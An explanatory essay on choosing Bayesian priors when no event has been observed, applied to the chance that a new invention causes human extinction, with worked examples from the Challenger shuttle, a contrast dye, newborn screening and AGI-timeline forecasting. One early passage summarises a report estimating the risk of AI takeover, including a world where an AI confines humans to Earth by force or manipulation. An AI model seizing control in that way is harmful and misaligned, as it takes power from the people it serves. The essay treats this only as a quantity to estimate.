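# Choosing a prior for the chance that a new technology causes human extinction, when none has done so

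## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An invention counts as threatening here if a reasonable observer at the time might have feared that it would cause human extinction. There have been n threatening inventions so far, and none has caused extinction. What probability of extinction should we give the next one?

Statisticians call estimating the chance of an event that is conceivable but absent from the data a zero-numerator problem. Most examples are ordinary. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) mentions a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial that found no major side effects and an airline that has never had a fatality. The same arithmetic applies to extinction, although the stakes are higher and the data much thinner.

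Forecasters ask the question because they want a starting estimate. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, needed one for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would outperform people in every area. He drew on research suggesting that good forecasters start with how often similar things have happened, then adjust for the case at hand. Physicists have faced a version of the question before running new particle colliders. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, cites estimates of the risk from one collider that range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. The question also matters to policymakers, who must decide how much attention each danger deserves.

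### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments in which people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Existential risk is a broader term that also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's prospects, including a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers. Global catastrophe is broader still and has no agreed definition. One proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, another at a tenth of the world's population.

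The historical record includes global catastrophes but no human extinction. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, which makes it a global catastrophe by the 10-million threshold but not by the other. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists in the 15th and 16th centuries killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Disease, not a new technology, caused the deaths in both cases, but they show that someone who studies large disasters has past events to count. The number of events depends on the threshold.

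Freitas-Groff measures permanent loss of human control separately from extinction. His measure, which he calls takeover, is the share of the resources otherwise available to people that an AI system would come to control. His extinction figures leave out worlds in which people survive but have lost their say over the future. He suggests that one such world, in which force or manipulation keeps humans confined to Earth, could be ten times as likely as extinction. The nearest precedents he finds for takeover are inventions that transformed the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. Because such transformations have happened, the starting assumption matters less for takeover than for extinction. The precedents are loose, though, since a society can change completely without losing control of itself, and no stretch of history is long enough to prove that a loss of control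 is permanent.

Anyone who counts human extinctions will count zero, because extinction would leave nobody to record it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave no observers. A collapse or a loss of control would leave people who could record it. The calculations below concern extinction alone.

### Why zero out of nine does not mean zero

The natural estimate of a probability is the observed frequency, which is the number of events divided by the number of trials. A trial is one occasion on which extinction could have happened, counted as a yes or a no. Here a trial is usually one invention. The extinction rate is the unknown probability of extinction in any one trial. With no extinctions in n trials, the observed frequency is 0/n, which is zero for any n.

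Suppose a workshop buys a new machine and runs it nine times without a failure. The observed frequency of failure is 0/9, but this doesn't show that the machine cannot fail, because a machine that sometimes fails can also have nine good runs in a row. If it fails on a proportion p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁹.

| True failure rate per run | Chance of nine runs without a failure |
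|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 40% | 1% |

Nine good runs are strong evidence against a failure rate of 40%, but they do little to separate 1% from 5%. Even a machine that fails one time in ten would get through all nine more than a third of the time. The last row gives an upper bound at the 1% level, which means that if the true rate were above about 40%, a run of nine survivals would have had less than a 1% chance of happening. The workshop can more or less dismiss rates above this bound, but shouldn't treat the bound as a best guess at the rate.

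The observed frequency is also 0 whether there have been nine runs without a failure or nine thousand, although the longer record is far more reassuring. If the first failure comes on run N, the estimate jumps from 0 to 1/N, which Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, describes as an infinite relative increase. A workshop can correct its estimate after the first breakdown, but with extinction, every decision that matters comes before the first event.

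A technology can be dangerous even if it has never had a disaster, as the Space Shuttle was. The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew, an observed frequency of 0/24, before Challenger was destroyed on the 25th flight in January 1986. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's risk model and thirty years of flight experience to estimate the risk at each stage, and found that it had not fallen appreciably over those first 25 flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, put the risk on the first flight, in hindsight, at 1 in 12. An engineering estimate from 1982 had put the chance of losing a crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

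At a rate of 1 in 12, a run of 24 safe flights would happen about one time in eight, so it would not be very surprising. The 1 in 12 figure calls for some caution because the people who built the model behind it already knew about the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Even so, Benjamin and colleagues attribute much of the earlier underestimate to overconfidence from past successes. The Rogers Commission made the same criticism in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Earlier shuttles had returned with eroded joint seals, and people took their safe return as evidence that the design was sound. The report compares this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

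The seals also show that a yes-or-no count loses information. The record counted a flight that returned with damaged seals as a success, the same as a flight with no damage. A list of threatening inventions has the same defect, because it counts a near miss as a survival.

### From a prior to a probability

A record of zero extinctions cannot produce a sensible probability by itself. Bayesian statistics adds a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown rate, chosen before looking at the record. Updating the prior with the record gives the posterior, which is the distribution of the rate given the evidence. The mean of the posterior is the probability of extinction on the next trial.

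For yes-or-no trials the usual choice is a Beta prior, mostly because the sums are easy. Beta(a, b) gives each possible rate p a weight proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

and its mean is a/(a + b). The numbers a and b have a simple reading. As Winkler and colleagues explain for a drug that may cause a bad reaction, the prior carries as much information as having already seen a reactions among a + b patients. For inventions, it acts like a extinctions and b survivals seen in advance. Neither number has to be whole.

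The evidence enters by multiplication. At a rate p, the chance of n survivals in a row is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the prior weight by this leaves the power of p alone and adds n to the power of (1 − p), so the result is another Beta distribution:

**Beta(a, b) and n survivals yield Beta(a, b + n), with mean a/(a + b + n).**

The survivals are simply added to b. The number a stays where the prior put it until an extinction happens.

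Suppose the workshop owner has used older machines from the same maker, which failed about once in 50 runs. If she gives that experience the weight of 50 runs, her prior is Beta(1, 49), with a mean of 2%. After nine good runs, her distribution becomes Beta(1, 58), and her probability of a failure on the tenth run is 1/59, or 1.7%. The new runs change her estimate only slightly, which seems right because she already knew a good deal. Her prior is called informative because it is built from knowledge of the case.

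A visitor who knows nothing about machines might prefer a prior that comes from a general rule. One common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which for a fixed number of yes-or-no trials is Beta(0.5, 0.5), and which comes from a rule designed to give the same answer however one expresses the rate. Freitas-Groff used it for inventions. His central example takes four lines:

- Prior: Beta(0.5, 0.5), with a mean of 0.5/1, or 50%.
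- Record: nine threatening inventions and no extinctions.
- Posterior: Beta(0.5, 9.5).
- Probability for the next invention: 0.5/(0.5 + 9.5) = 0.5/10, or 5%.

Freitas-Groff writes the same formula as 1/(2 + 2n). He was counting broad categories of invention, and his published figure of 0.050, or 1/20, implies that n = 9. The visitor to the workshop also gets 5%, because the formula depends only on n, not on whether n counts machines or inventions.

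The 5% is an average over a wide spread of possible rates. Under Beta(0.5, 9.5), there is a one in two chance that the rate is below 2.4% and about a 1 in 20 chance that it is above 19%. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution for this reason. The mean is enough for a single decision about one invention, but working out how several future inventions might turn out requires the spread, since those inventions may all share the same unknown rate.

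### The choices behind the 5%

Estimating the chance of extinction from past technologies requires deciding what counts as a trial. Freitas-Groff got 5% when he grouped related inventions together, and 0.6% when he counted them one by one, which made the list longer. The estimate also depends on when a trial ends. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing harm from medical treatments, gives two questions to ask about any study that reports no harm: how thoroughly did the investigators look, and how many patients did they follow, for how long? The part about time applies directly to nuclear weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the number of warheads still in existence at roughly 12,500, so counting nuclear weapons as a technology that humanity has survived treats an ongoing trial as finished.

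The calculation also assumes that the new invention belongs with the old ones. The past cases grouped with a new case are its reference class, and the choice of class can matter a great deal even when data are plentiful. Benjamin and colleagues found that, for nineteen rocket systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999, about 28% of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, against a long-run average of about 7%. A new rocket's first launch belongs to both the class of early launches and the class of all launches, so its estimated risk differs by a factor of about four depending on which class the analyst picks.

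The formula treats the trials within the chosen class as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about the rate. Rocket launches are not exchangeable, because engineers learn from each loss and so make later launches safer. Inventions may not be exchangeable either, because later ones may be more dangerous. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many scholars have observed that some of the most destructive technologies are recent. If danger grows with technical power, a long record of surviving older technologies is weaker evidence about the next one than its length suggests.

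The 0.5 in the numerator of 0.5/10 comes entirely from the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), because no extinction has been observed. Engineers face the same problem with prototypes that have never failed. Atwood and Vaurio (2014) call estimates from the Jeffreys prior pessimistic and say that data from similar equipment often give more accurate results. Freitas-Groff thinks his own figure should perhaps serve as an upper limit, since it ignores everything else people know, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

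However, the formula is not always pessimistic. Applied to the shuttle just before the Challenger flight, it gives 0.5/25, or 2%, which is well above the 1982 estimate but only about a quarter of the 1 in 12 that hindsight suggested for the first flight. The prior also looks odd before any evidence arrives. Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts half of its probability on rates above 50%, so a person who held it would have thought the first threatening invention had an even chance of killing everyone.

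## What probability theory says about a record of zero

In the formula a/(a + b + n), only n comes from the historical record. The prior sets a and b, and statisticians have proposed several general rules for choosing them when they know little about the case. The two most common choices are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). The choice between them usually makes little difference. With ten events in a hundred trials, the uniform prior gives a 10.8% chance of an event on the next trial, and the Jeffreys prior gives 10.4%. With no events in nine trials, however, they give 9.1% and 5%.

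### The uniform prior

The uniform prior gives every extinction rate between 0 and 1 the same weight. Averaging the chance of n survivals, (1 − p)^n, over all rates p gives the probability, before any trial has taken place, of surviving the first n:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same sum, the probability of surviving the first n + 1 trials is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the probability of surviving the next trial for someone who has already survived n, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability of extinction on the next trial is the remainder:

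**1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)**

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Thomas Bayes had argued for the same prior, in a paper published in 1763, as the right one for someone who knows nothing about the rate. According to *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, a textbook section, he seems to have had doubts about it, which may partly explain why he never published the paper in his lifetime.

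One reason for doubt is that "all rates are equally likely" means different things depending on how one describes the rate. Suppose an analyst asks about the chance p that a single invention causes extinction, and a colleague asks about the chance s that humanity survives ten inventions in a row. Either quantity determines the other, because s = (1 − p)^10. But if the colleague treats all values of s as equally likely, her prior for p works out as Beta(1, 10). After nine survivals she gets 1/20, or 5%, while the analyst gets 1/11, or 9.1%. Both claimed to know nothing, and both saw the same record. (Her 5% matches the Jeffreys figure only by coincidence.)

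### The Jeffreys prior

In 1946 the physicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that avoids this problem. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an experiment can be expected to pin down an unknown quantity. The rule, which Zhu and Lu (2004), in *The Counter-intuitive Non-informative Prior for the Bernoulli Family*, explain for students, is to make the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For yes-or-no trials this takes four steps:

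1. Let x be 1 if a trial ends in extinction and 0 if it does not. The logarithm of the probability of the result is x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p).
2. Differentiate twice with respect to p and change the sign. This gives x/p² + (1 − x)/(1 − p)².
3. Take the average over possible results. Since x is equal to p on average, the Fisher information is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), or 1/[p(1 − p)]. A fixed number of trials, n, carries n times as much, which doesn't alter the shape.
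4. Take the square root. The prior is proportional to p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2), which is Beta(0.5, 0.5).

The result has a high density near 0 and 1 and a low density in the middle, because it takes fewer trials to tell a rate of 1% from 2% than to tell 50% from 51%. A single trial provides about 25 times as much information when the rate is 1% as when it is 50%. The rule therefore gives a narrow band of rates around 1% about five times the weight of an equally narrow band around 50%.

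To see why the description of the rate no longer matters, let θ be any other quantity that determines p, such as the colleague's chance of surviving ten inventions. Write I for the Fisher information. By the chain rule,

I(θ) = I(p) × (dp/dθ)², so √I(θ) = √I(p) × |dp/dθ|

Rewriting any probability density in terms of θ instead of p multiplies it by the factor |dp/dθ|. Applying Jeffreys' rule to θ therefore gives the same prior as applying it to p and then converting the result to θ, so the analyst and her colleague would now agree.

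After n survivals, this prior gives a probability of extinction on the next trial of 0.5/(n + 1), which equals the 1/(2n + 2) that Freitas-Groff used.

### Trials that run until the first event

Fisher information is an average over all the results an experiment might have produced, so it depends on the plan of the experiment. The derivation above assumes a number of trials fixed in advance. This doesn't fit human history very well, since an extinction would end the trials.

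Suppose instead that trials run until the first extinction, with m survivals before it. The probability of this result is p(1 − p)^m. Taking logarithms, differentiating twice and changing the sign gives 1/p² + m/(1 − p)². The average number of survivals before the first extinction is (1 − p)/p, so the Fisher information is

1/p² + 1/[p(1 − p)] = 1/[p²(1 − p)]

and its square root gives a prior proportional to **1/(p√(1 − p))**.

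Bernardo (1997), in *Non-informative priors do not exist*, gives the same prior for this kind of experiment and points out that it is improper. Its weight grows so fast near p = 0 that the total is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution. Statisticians often use improper priors anyway, provided the data produce a proper posterior, which has a finite total. A single extinction would make the posterior proper, because it multiplies the weight by p and cancels the prior's factor of 1/p. A run of n survivals multiplies the weight by (1 − p)^n, which is close to 1 when p is close to 0, so the total stays infinite. Without an extinction, the posterior is therefore improper and gives no probability that the next invention will cause one.

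Bernardo mentions one repair, excluding rates below some small positive floor, but the answer then depends largely on the floor. After nine survivals, a floor of one in a thousand gives a mean of 2.5%, a floor of one in a million gives 0.95%, and a floor of one in a billion gives 0.59%. More generally, Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, take a badly behaved posterior from an improper prior as a sign that the problem itself may be hard, and they expect a vague but proper prior to run into similar trouble.

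Under a more realistic plan, counting would stop at the ninth invention or the first extinction, whichever came first. Jeffreys' rule then gives a proper prior and a probability of about 4.3% that the next invention causes extinction, close to the 5% for a fixed number of trials. The breakdown comes from assuming that counting would continue until an extinction occurred, when in fact we are looking at the record partway through.

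The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), fails in a similar way. It is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], and it appeals because it seems to add nothing to the record. A Beta(c, c) prior and n survivals give a mean of c/(2c + n), which moves towards the observed frequency of zero as c shrinks. At c = 0 the weight near p = 0 is again infinite, and survivals cannot make it finite. Zhu and Lu show that as c shrinks, Beta(c, c) approaches a distribution with half its probability at a rate of exactly 0 and half at exactly 1. Someone who took that limit literally would think that a new machine either always fails or never does, and after one good run would be certain that it could never fail.

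The two priors that fail are Beta(0, 0.5) and Beta(0, 0). In both, a starts at zero and survivals cannot raise it.

### How far the record moves each prior

The table gives the probability of extinction on the next trial for two record lengths, Freitas-Groff's count of broad categories and his count of individual inventions. The last row uses a prior that Winkler and colleagues built for a medical test, as an example of a prior based on a firm belief that the rate is around one in a thousand.

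| Prior | Before any trial | After 9 survivals | After 81 survivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 5% | 0.61% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.093% |

The uniform prior carries as much weight as two trials and the Jeffreys prior as much as one, so nine real trials outweigh either of them and bring the estimate well below its starting value of 50%. Beta(1, 999) carries as much weight as a thousand trials, and 81 survivals lower its mean by only about 7%, because someone who already expects one extinction in a thousand trials learns little from seeing none in 81.

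In the first two rows, the record outweighs the starting mean, but the choice between a = 1 and a = 0.5 still matters. When n is large, the formula is roughly a/n, so doubling a doubles the estimate. The uniform estimate is 1.8 times the Jeffreys estimate after nine survivals and 1.98 times after 81, and the ratio approaches 2 as the record grows. More data therefore shrinks the gap in percentage points but widens it in relative terms, although people often expect more data to bring two analysts together.

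The same difference appears in forecasts that cover several inventions. After nine survivals, the chance that one of the next nine inventions causes extinction is 47% under the uniform prior and 29% under the Jeffreys prior.

### What the Jeffreys prior implies before any evidence

A prior can look harmless as a formula and still imply things that nobody believes. Besides even odds that the first threatening invention would be fatal, a person who started from Beta(0.5, 0.5) would have had to accept the following:

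| Claim | Probability under Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|
| More than nine in ten threatening inventions cause extinction | 20% |
| Fewer than one in a hundred do | 6% |
| Fewer than one in a thousand do | 2% |
| Humanity survives the first nine | 18.5% |
| Humanity survives the first 81 | 6.3% |

The chance of surviving the first nine trials is the product 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × … × 17/18, where each factor is the chance of surviving a trial after surviving all the earlier ones. The uniform prior gives even lower chances of survival, 10% for nine trials and 1.2% for 81.

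The prior makes it three times as likely that nearly all threatening inventions are fatal as that fewer than 1% are. It is hard to think of anyone who would have accepted those odds without some alarming reason. Nine survivals correct much of this. They raise the probability that the rate is below 1% from 6% to 33%, and reduce the probability that it is above 90% to almost zero. But the 5% estimate still comes from a starting point that was far too pessimistic. Freitas-Groff himself gives the 50/50 start as one reason to expect his extinction estimates to be too high.

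The same complaint has been made when the event is welcome. In his 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson used these methods to forecast when researchers would build AGI, treating each year of research as a trial that might succeed. He found that the Jeffreys prior would have given an 82% chance of success within the first ten years, and the uniform prior 91%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. He pointed out that some of the excess optimism remains after updating on the years without success, so correcting the starting value would lower the forecast today.

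### If no invention can cause extinction

Under any Beta(a, b) prior with a > 0, extinction is eventually certain if threatening inventions keep arriving. With the uniform prior and nine survivals, the chance of surviving the next m inventions is 10/(10 + m), which is 9% for the next hundred and falls towards zero as m grows.

Nuño Sempere objected to this in a comment on *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a forum post by RobertHarling (2020). The post uses an analogy from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each new technology is a ball drawn blindly from an urn and a black ball means extinction. Sempere said he would assign some probability to the urn having no black balls. In his experience, Laplace's rule tends to give probabilities that are too high.

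A mixture of two priors can express his idea. Suppose an analyst puts half her weight on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half according to the Jeffreys prior. After nine survivals, the calculation goes like this:

- Chance of nine survivals if the rate is zero: 100%.
- Chance of nine survivals under the Jeffreys prior: 18.5%.
- Weight left on the Jeffreys half: 0.185/(1 + 0.185), or 15.6%.
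- Probability for the next invention: 15.6% × 5%, or about 0.8%.

After 81 survivals, the weight on the Jeffreys half is 5.9% and the probability for the next invention is 5.9% × 0.61%, or about 0.04%. Allowing for a rate of zero cuts the Jeffreys estimate by a factor of more than six after nine survivals and by a factor of 17 after 81. Extinction is also no longer certain in the long run. After nine survivals, the analyst thinks there is an 84% chance that no invention will ever wipe out humanity, even if people go on inventing forever.

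The choice of 50% is arbitrary, and it affects the result. In his own problem, Davidson gave an initial weight of 10% to 20% to the analogous possibility that nobody will ever build AGI. If the analyst puts 10% on a rate of zero, she gets 3.1% after nine survivals and 0.22% after 81. With 20%, she gets 2.1% and 0.12%.

She doesn't have to believe that the rate is exactly zero for this to work. If the true rate were one in a million, humanity would have a 99.99% chance of surviving 81 inventions, so the record is almost as likely under that rate as under a rate of zero. A lump of probability close to zero would lower the estimate in much the same way.

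The size of the drop depends just as much on the prior used for the other half. Suppose a second analyst also puts half her weight on zero but uses Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%, for the rest. Her overall probability for the first invention is 0.5%, against 25% for the analyst who used Jeffreys. After nine survivals, hers is 0.44%. After 81 it is 0.20%, more than five times the first analyst's figure. Under the Jeffreys prior, 81 survivals had only a 6% chance, so seeing them moves nearly all the weight onto zero. Under Beta(1, 99) they had a 55% chance, so that half keeps much more of its weight. The 0.04% figure is therefore low partly because the hypothesis of no danger was paired with an alternative that predicted the record very poorly.

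### Choosing the first-trial probability openly

Davidson's solution is to have the analyst state and defend the starting value. He describes a Beta prior with two numbers that are easier to think about than a and b. The **first-trial probability**, a/(a + b), is the probability that the event happens on the first trial. The number of virtual successes, a, controls how quickly the estimate falls as trials pass without the event. For extinction, it makes more sense to call these virtual extinctions.

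If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual extinctions, then a is v and a + b is vN. After n survivals the mean is v/(vN + n), which simplifies to

**1/(N + n/v)**

The estimate depends mainly on the first-trial probability while n/v is much smaller than N, and mainly on the record once n/v is much larger than N. It falls to half its starting value when n reaches vN. The uniform prior corresponds to N = 2 and v = 1, the Jeffreys prior to N = 2 and v = 0.5, and Beta(1, 999) to N = 1,000 and v = 1.

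| First-trial probability | n = 9, v = 1 | n = 9, v = 0.5 | n = 81, v = 1 | n = 81, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 9.1% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.61% |
| 1 in 10 | 5.3% | 3.6% | 1.1% | 0.58% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.92% | 0.85% | 0.55% | 0.38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.099% | 0.098% | 0.093% | 0.086% |

After 81 survivals, the estimate depends little on whether the analyst started at one in two or one in ten, but heavily on whether she started at one in a hundred or one in a thousand, because 81 survivals are too few to tell those rates apart. Davidson found the same pattern in his problem. Switching between half a virtual success and one changed his forecast by less than a factor of two, while plausible changes in the first-trial probability affected it more than any other input.

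To choose a first-trial probability, he looked at groups of comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He asked what chance of success in the first year would be reasonable for a typical member of each group. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and thought anything above 1 in 50 or below 1 in 3,000 would be hard to defend. These numbers are for building AGI. An analyst estimating the chance of extinction would need different evidence, such as the record of smaller disasters, but could use the same method, which lets critics see the assumption and dispute it.

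Under the uniform prior, the result depends on how finely the trials are divided. The chance of AGI in the first ten years of research is 91% if each trial is a year and 99% if each trial is a month. Jeffreys' invariance doesn't help here, since it applies to different descriptions of the rate and not to different ways of dividing the trials. Davidson addresses the problem by setting the probability of the event over a fixed stretch of history and deriving the first-trial probability from that.

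Suppose an analyst would have given humanity a 90% chance of surviving all the threatening inventions so far. With one virtual extinction and nine broad categories, her prior is Beta(1, 81), and she gets 1/91, or 1.1%, for the next category. If she divides the same history into 81 inventions, her prior is Beta(1, 729), and she gets 1/811, or 0.12%, for the next invention. The chance of extinction from the next nine inventions is then 1/91 again, so if a category contains nine inventions, the two ways of counting give the same risk per category.

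Much of the gap between Freitas-Groff's 5% and 0.6% also comes from a difference in units, since the first is the chance of extinction per category of technology and the second is the chance per invention. If each category contains nine inventions, the two figures mostly describe the same danger. Under the Jeffreys prior, 81 survivals give a 5.1% chance of extinction over the next nine inventions, close to the 5% for one category.

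One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's framework, objected that no clear-cut first trial exists and that giving it a probability makes no sense. This objection is somewhat persuasive for inventions, because nobody can say which was the first threatening one. A defender could reply that the first-trial probability is only a way of stating the prior's mean, and that anyone who uses the Jeffreys prior has also chosen one, of 50%.

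### What statisticians disagree about

Some statisticians would rather report an upper bound than choose a prior. The best-known bound is the rule of three, which states that after n trials with no events, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. It follows from the same reasoning as the 40% bound for the workshop's machine, at the 5% level instead of 1%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

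For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. For 81 trials the rule gives 3.7%, and the exact bound is 3.6%. For nine trials it gives 33% against an exact 28%, because the approximation is poor when n is small.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, used this bound to compare priors. They found that only two common general-purpose priors, the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner, give upper limits that agree with the rule, and they took this as support for the uniform prior. They also pointed out that the rule limits the average number of events in a second experiment of the same size, though people commonly read it as a limit on the actual number. The actual number can be higher by chance, so they suggested a rule of four for limiting it.

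The Jeffreys prior gives tighter limits, with a 95% limit of about 19% after nine survivals. But if the true rate were just above 19%, nine survivals would still happen about 15% of the time, so an analyst using this limit would be wrong about three times as often as the expected 5%. Tuyl (2017) extended the defence of the uniform prior to trials with several possible outcomes in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, and found that a prior designed for general use was inadequate there when some outcomes had never occurred. Kass and Wasserman note that Jeffreys himself used a flat prior for quantities confined to a bounded interval, and for probabilities in his work on testing hypotheses.

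Bernardo argues for Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior. He considers invariance essential and would not take seriously any general-purpose prior without it. He also argues that, for a single unknown rate, the data can be expected to add the most information under this prior, which therefore lets the data dominate the conclusion as far as possible. In large samples, a limit with 95% posterior probability under this prior also holds close to 95% of the time. The 15% error rate above shows that nine trials are not enough for this.

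Zhu and Lu offer a simpler argument, which they present as a classroom illustration rather than a serious criterion. The uniform prior adds two imaginary observations to the record and the Jeffreys prior adds only one, so the Jeffreys prior has less influence. The same argument favours the Haldane prior even more, because it adds none, but the estimate then depends on the record alone and is zero. That estimate is absurd, so having little influence cannot be the only aim in choosing a prior.

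Bernardo defends such a prior by treating its posterior as the answer to a "what if" question: what could someone conclude if the data dominated their prior beliefs? He says that the posterior need not match his own beliefs and that he would not systematically bet on it. He uses the same reasoning to answer critics who say a prior should not change with the plan of the experiment. A different experiment poses a different "what if" question, so he expects a different prior. This position is coherent, but a forecaster who wants to know how worried to be about extinction needs a probability to bet on.

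Jeffreys, too, came to see such priors as conventions. According to Kass and Wasserman, he at first believed that a given body of evidence justified exactly one probability, but later compared choosing a prior to choosing units of measurement, which scientists could settle by international agreement. However, an agreed prior for extinction would partly determine the estimated risk, whereas switching from metres to feet changes only how a length is expressed.

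Kass and Wasserman conclude that it is dangerous to put faith in any default prior when samples are small relative to the number of quantities being estimated, though they still find Jeffreys' rules reasonable in large samples. Inventions involve only one unknown rate, but the large-sample results work well only when the expected number of events is large too. At a rate of 1%, even 81 trials would produce fewer than one extinction on average. Statisticians have not settled on a default for this situation. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, compared several priors for a radiation detector that has counted nothing and preferred yet another, based on maximum entropy.

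Winkler and colleagues reject the search for a default prior when no events have occurred. They point out that supposedly uninformative priors give conflicting answers, and that symmetrical ones are rarely believable. With no events in ten trials, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an event ranges from nearly zero to 23.8%, depending on which Beta(a, a) prior is used, with a between 0 and 1. They recommend basing the prior on what people actually know.

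Winkler and colleagues' main example is a dye that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye has had one. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old dye. Winkler and colleagues assumed that the new dye would probably resemble the old one. They set the prior mean at 0.15% and allowed a 5% chance that the rate was above 0.75%, which gives a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%.

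This is much more sensible than 1.8%, but an informative prior can have strange implications too. If the new dye were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction, so their record is very weak evidence of an improvement. Yet the estimate fell by a factor of seven, because the value of a is tiny. Beta(0.042, 27.96) gives slightly more than a 50% chance that the reaction rate is below one in 500 million, which few doctors would believe about any dye. The mean and the upper limit were both reasonable, but the formula determined the prior's shape near zero, which strongly affects the answer when the record contains no events.

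Their other example shows why an upper limit is a poor substitute for a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the test had never given a false positive. Winkler and colleagues got a 1.8% chance that Casey was ill when they used the rule of three as a cautious estimate of that rate, and 100% when they used the observed frequency of zero. After consulting medical experts, they chose a Beta(1, 999) prior. Updating it on the 13,000 negatives gave a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance that she was ill. A higher false-positive rate makes a positive result less worrying, so the supposedly cautious estimate had understated the danger by a factor of almost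 three.

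## A count of threatening inventions

Once an analyst has chosen a prior, the estimate depends only on how many threatening inventions humanity has survived. Freitas-Groff took his counts from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He called the resulting posteriors "naïve" because they use only a Jeffreys prior and a count of inventions.

He counted in three ways:

- For the category count, he pulled out every invention for which he could construct a story about how it would risk an "extinction-like catastrophe". He then counted how many fairly distinct categories these inventions formed.
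- For the single-invention count, he took inventions of the same kind one at a time.
- For the share-based count, he began with emerging technologies and worked out what share of them come with a plausible claim of extinction risk. He used that share to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening.

Substituting each count for n in 1/(2 + 2n) gives the chance that a new threatening invention causes extinction within a set number of years.

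| Count | Chance within 50 years | Implied n | Chance within 10 years | Implied n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 5.0% | 9 | 4.5% | 10 |
| Single inventions | 0.61% | 81 | 0.54% | 91 |
| Share-based | 6.3% | 6.9 | 5.9% | 7.5 |

Freitas-Groff's tables give only the probabilities, so the values of n are reconstructed by solving the formula for n, which gives n = 1/(2 × probability) − 1. Working backwards from his upper bounds, which he calculated with a different formula, gives the same six counts, so the reconstruction is probably right.

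The report doesn't name the inventions he counted, but refers to a worksheet called "Other Inventions". Someone with only the report can therefore check the arithmetic, but not whether gunpowder, for example, is on the list. The count matters because the highest estimate in the table is ten times the lowest, and all of that difference comes from the counting, since the prior is the same throughout.

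### What makes a story plausible

The single-invention count and the share-based count both estimate how many past inventions would have looked threatening, but the first gives 81 and the second about 7. Freitas-Groff's separate figures for transformative inventions imply that the timeline included about 440 inventions old enough to enter the 50-year estimates. About 18% of past inventions were therefore threatening by the story test, while the share he found among emerging technologies must have been only about 1.6%.

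One reason for the gap may be that a determined person could easily construct a story for the domestication of animals, which exposed people to new diseases, or for the control of fire. The share-based count requires a plausible claim of extinction risk, which is a higher standard. Also, the story only had to end in an extinction-like catastrophe, while the estimate is for extinction itself. An invention that could at worst have destroyed a civilisation might be listed and then counted as evidence that inventions do not cause extinction.

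Hindsight also distorts the count. A person writing in 2023 knows about germs, and so can tell a frightening story about the first cities that none of their inhabitants could have told. This makes the list too long. But knowing that a machine turned out to be harmless can make it hard to take an old fear of it seriously, which makes the list too short. The totals don't show which effect was stronger.

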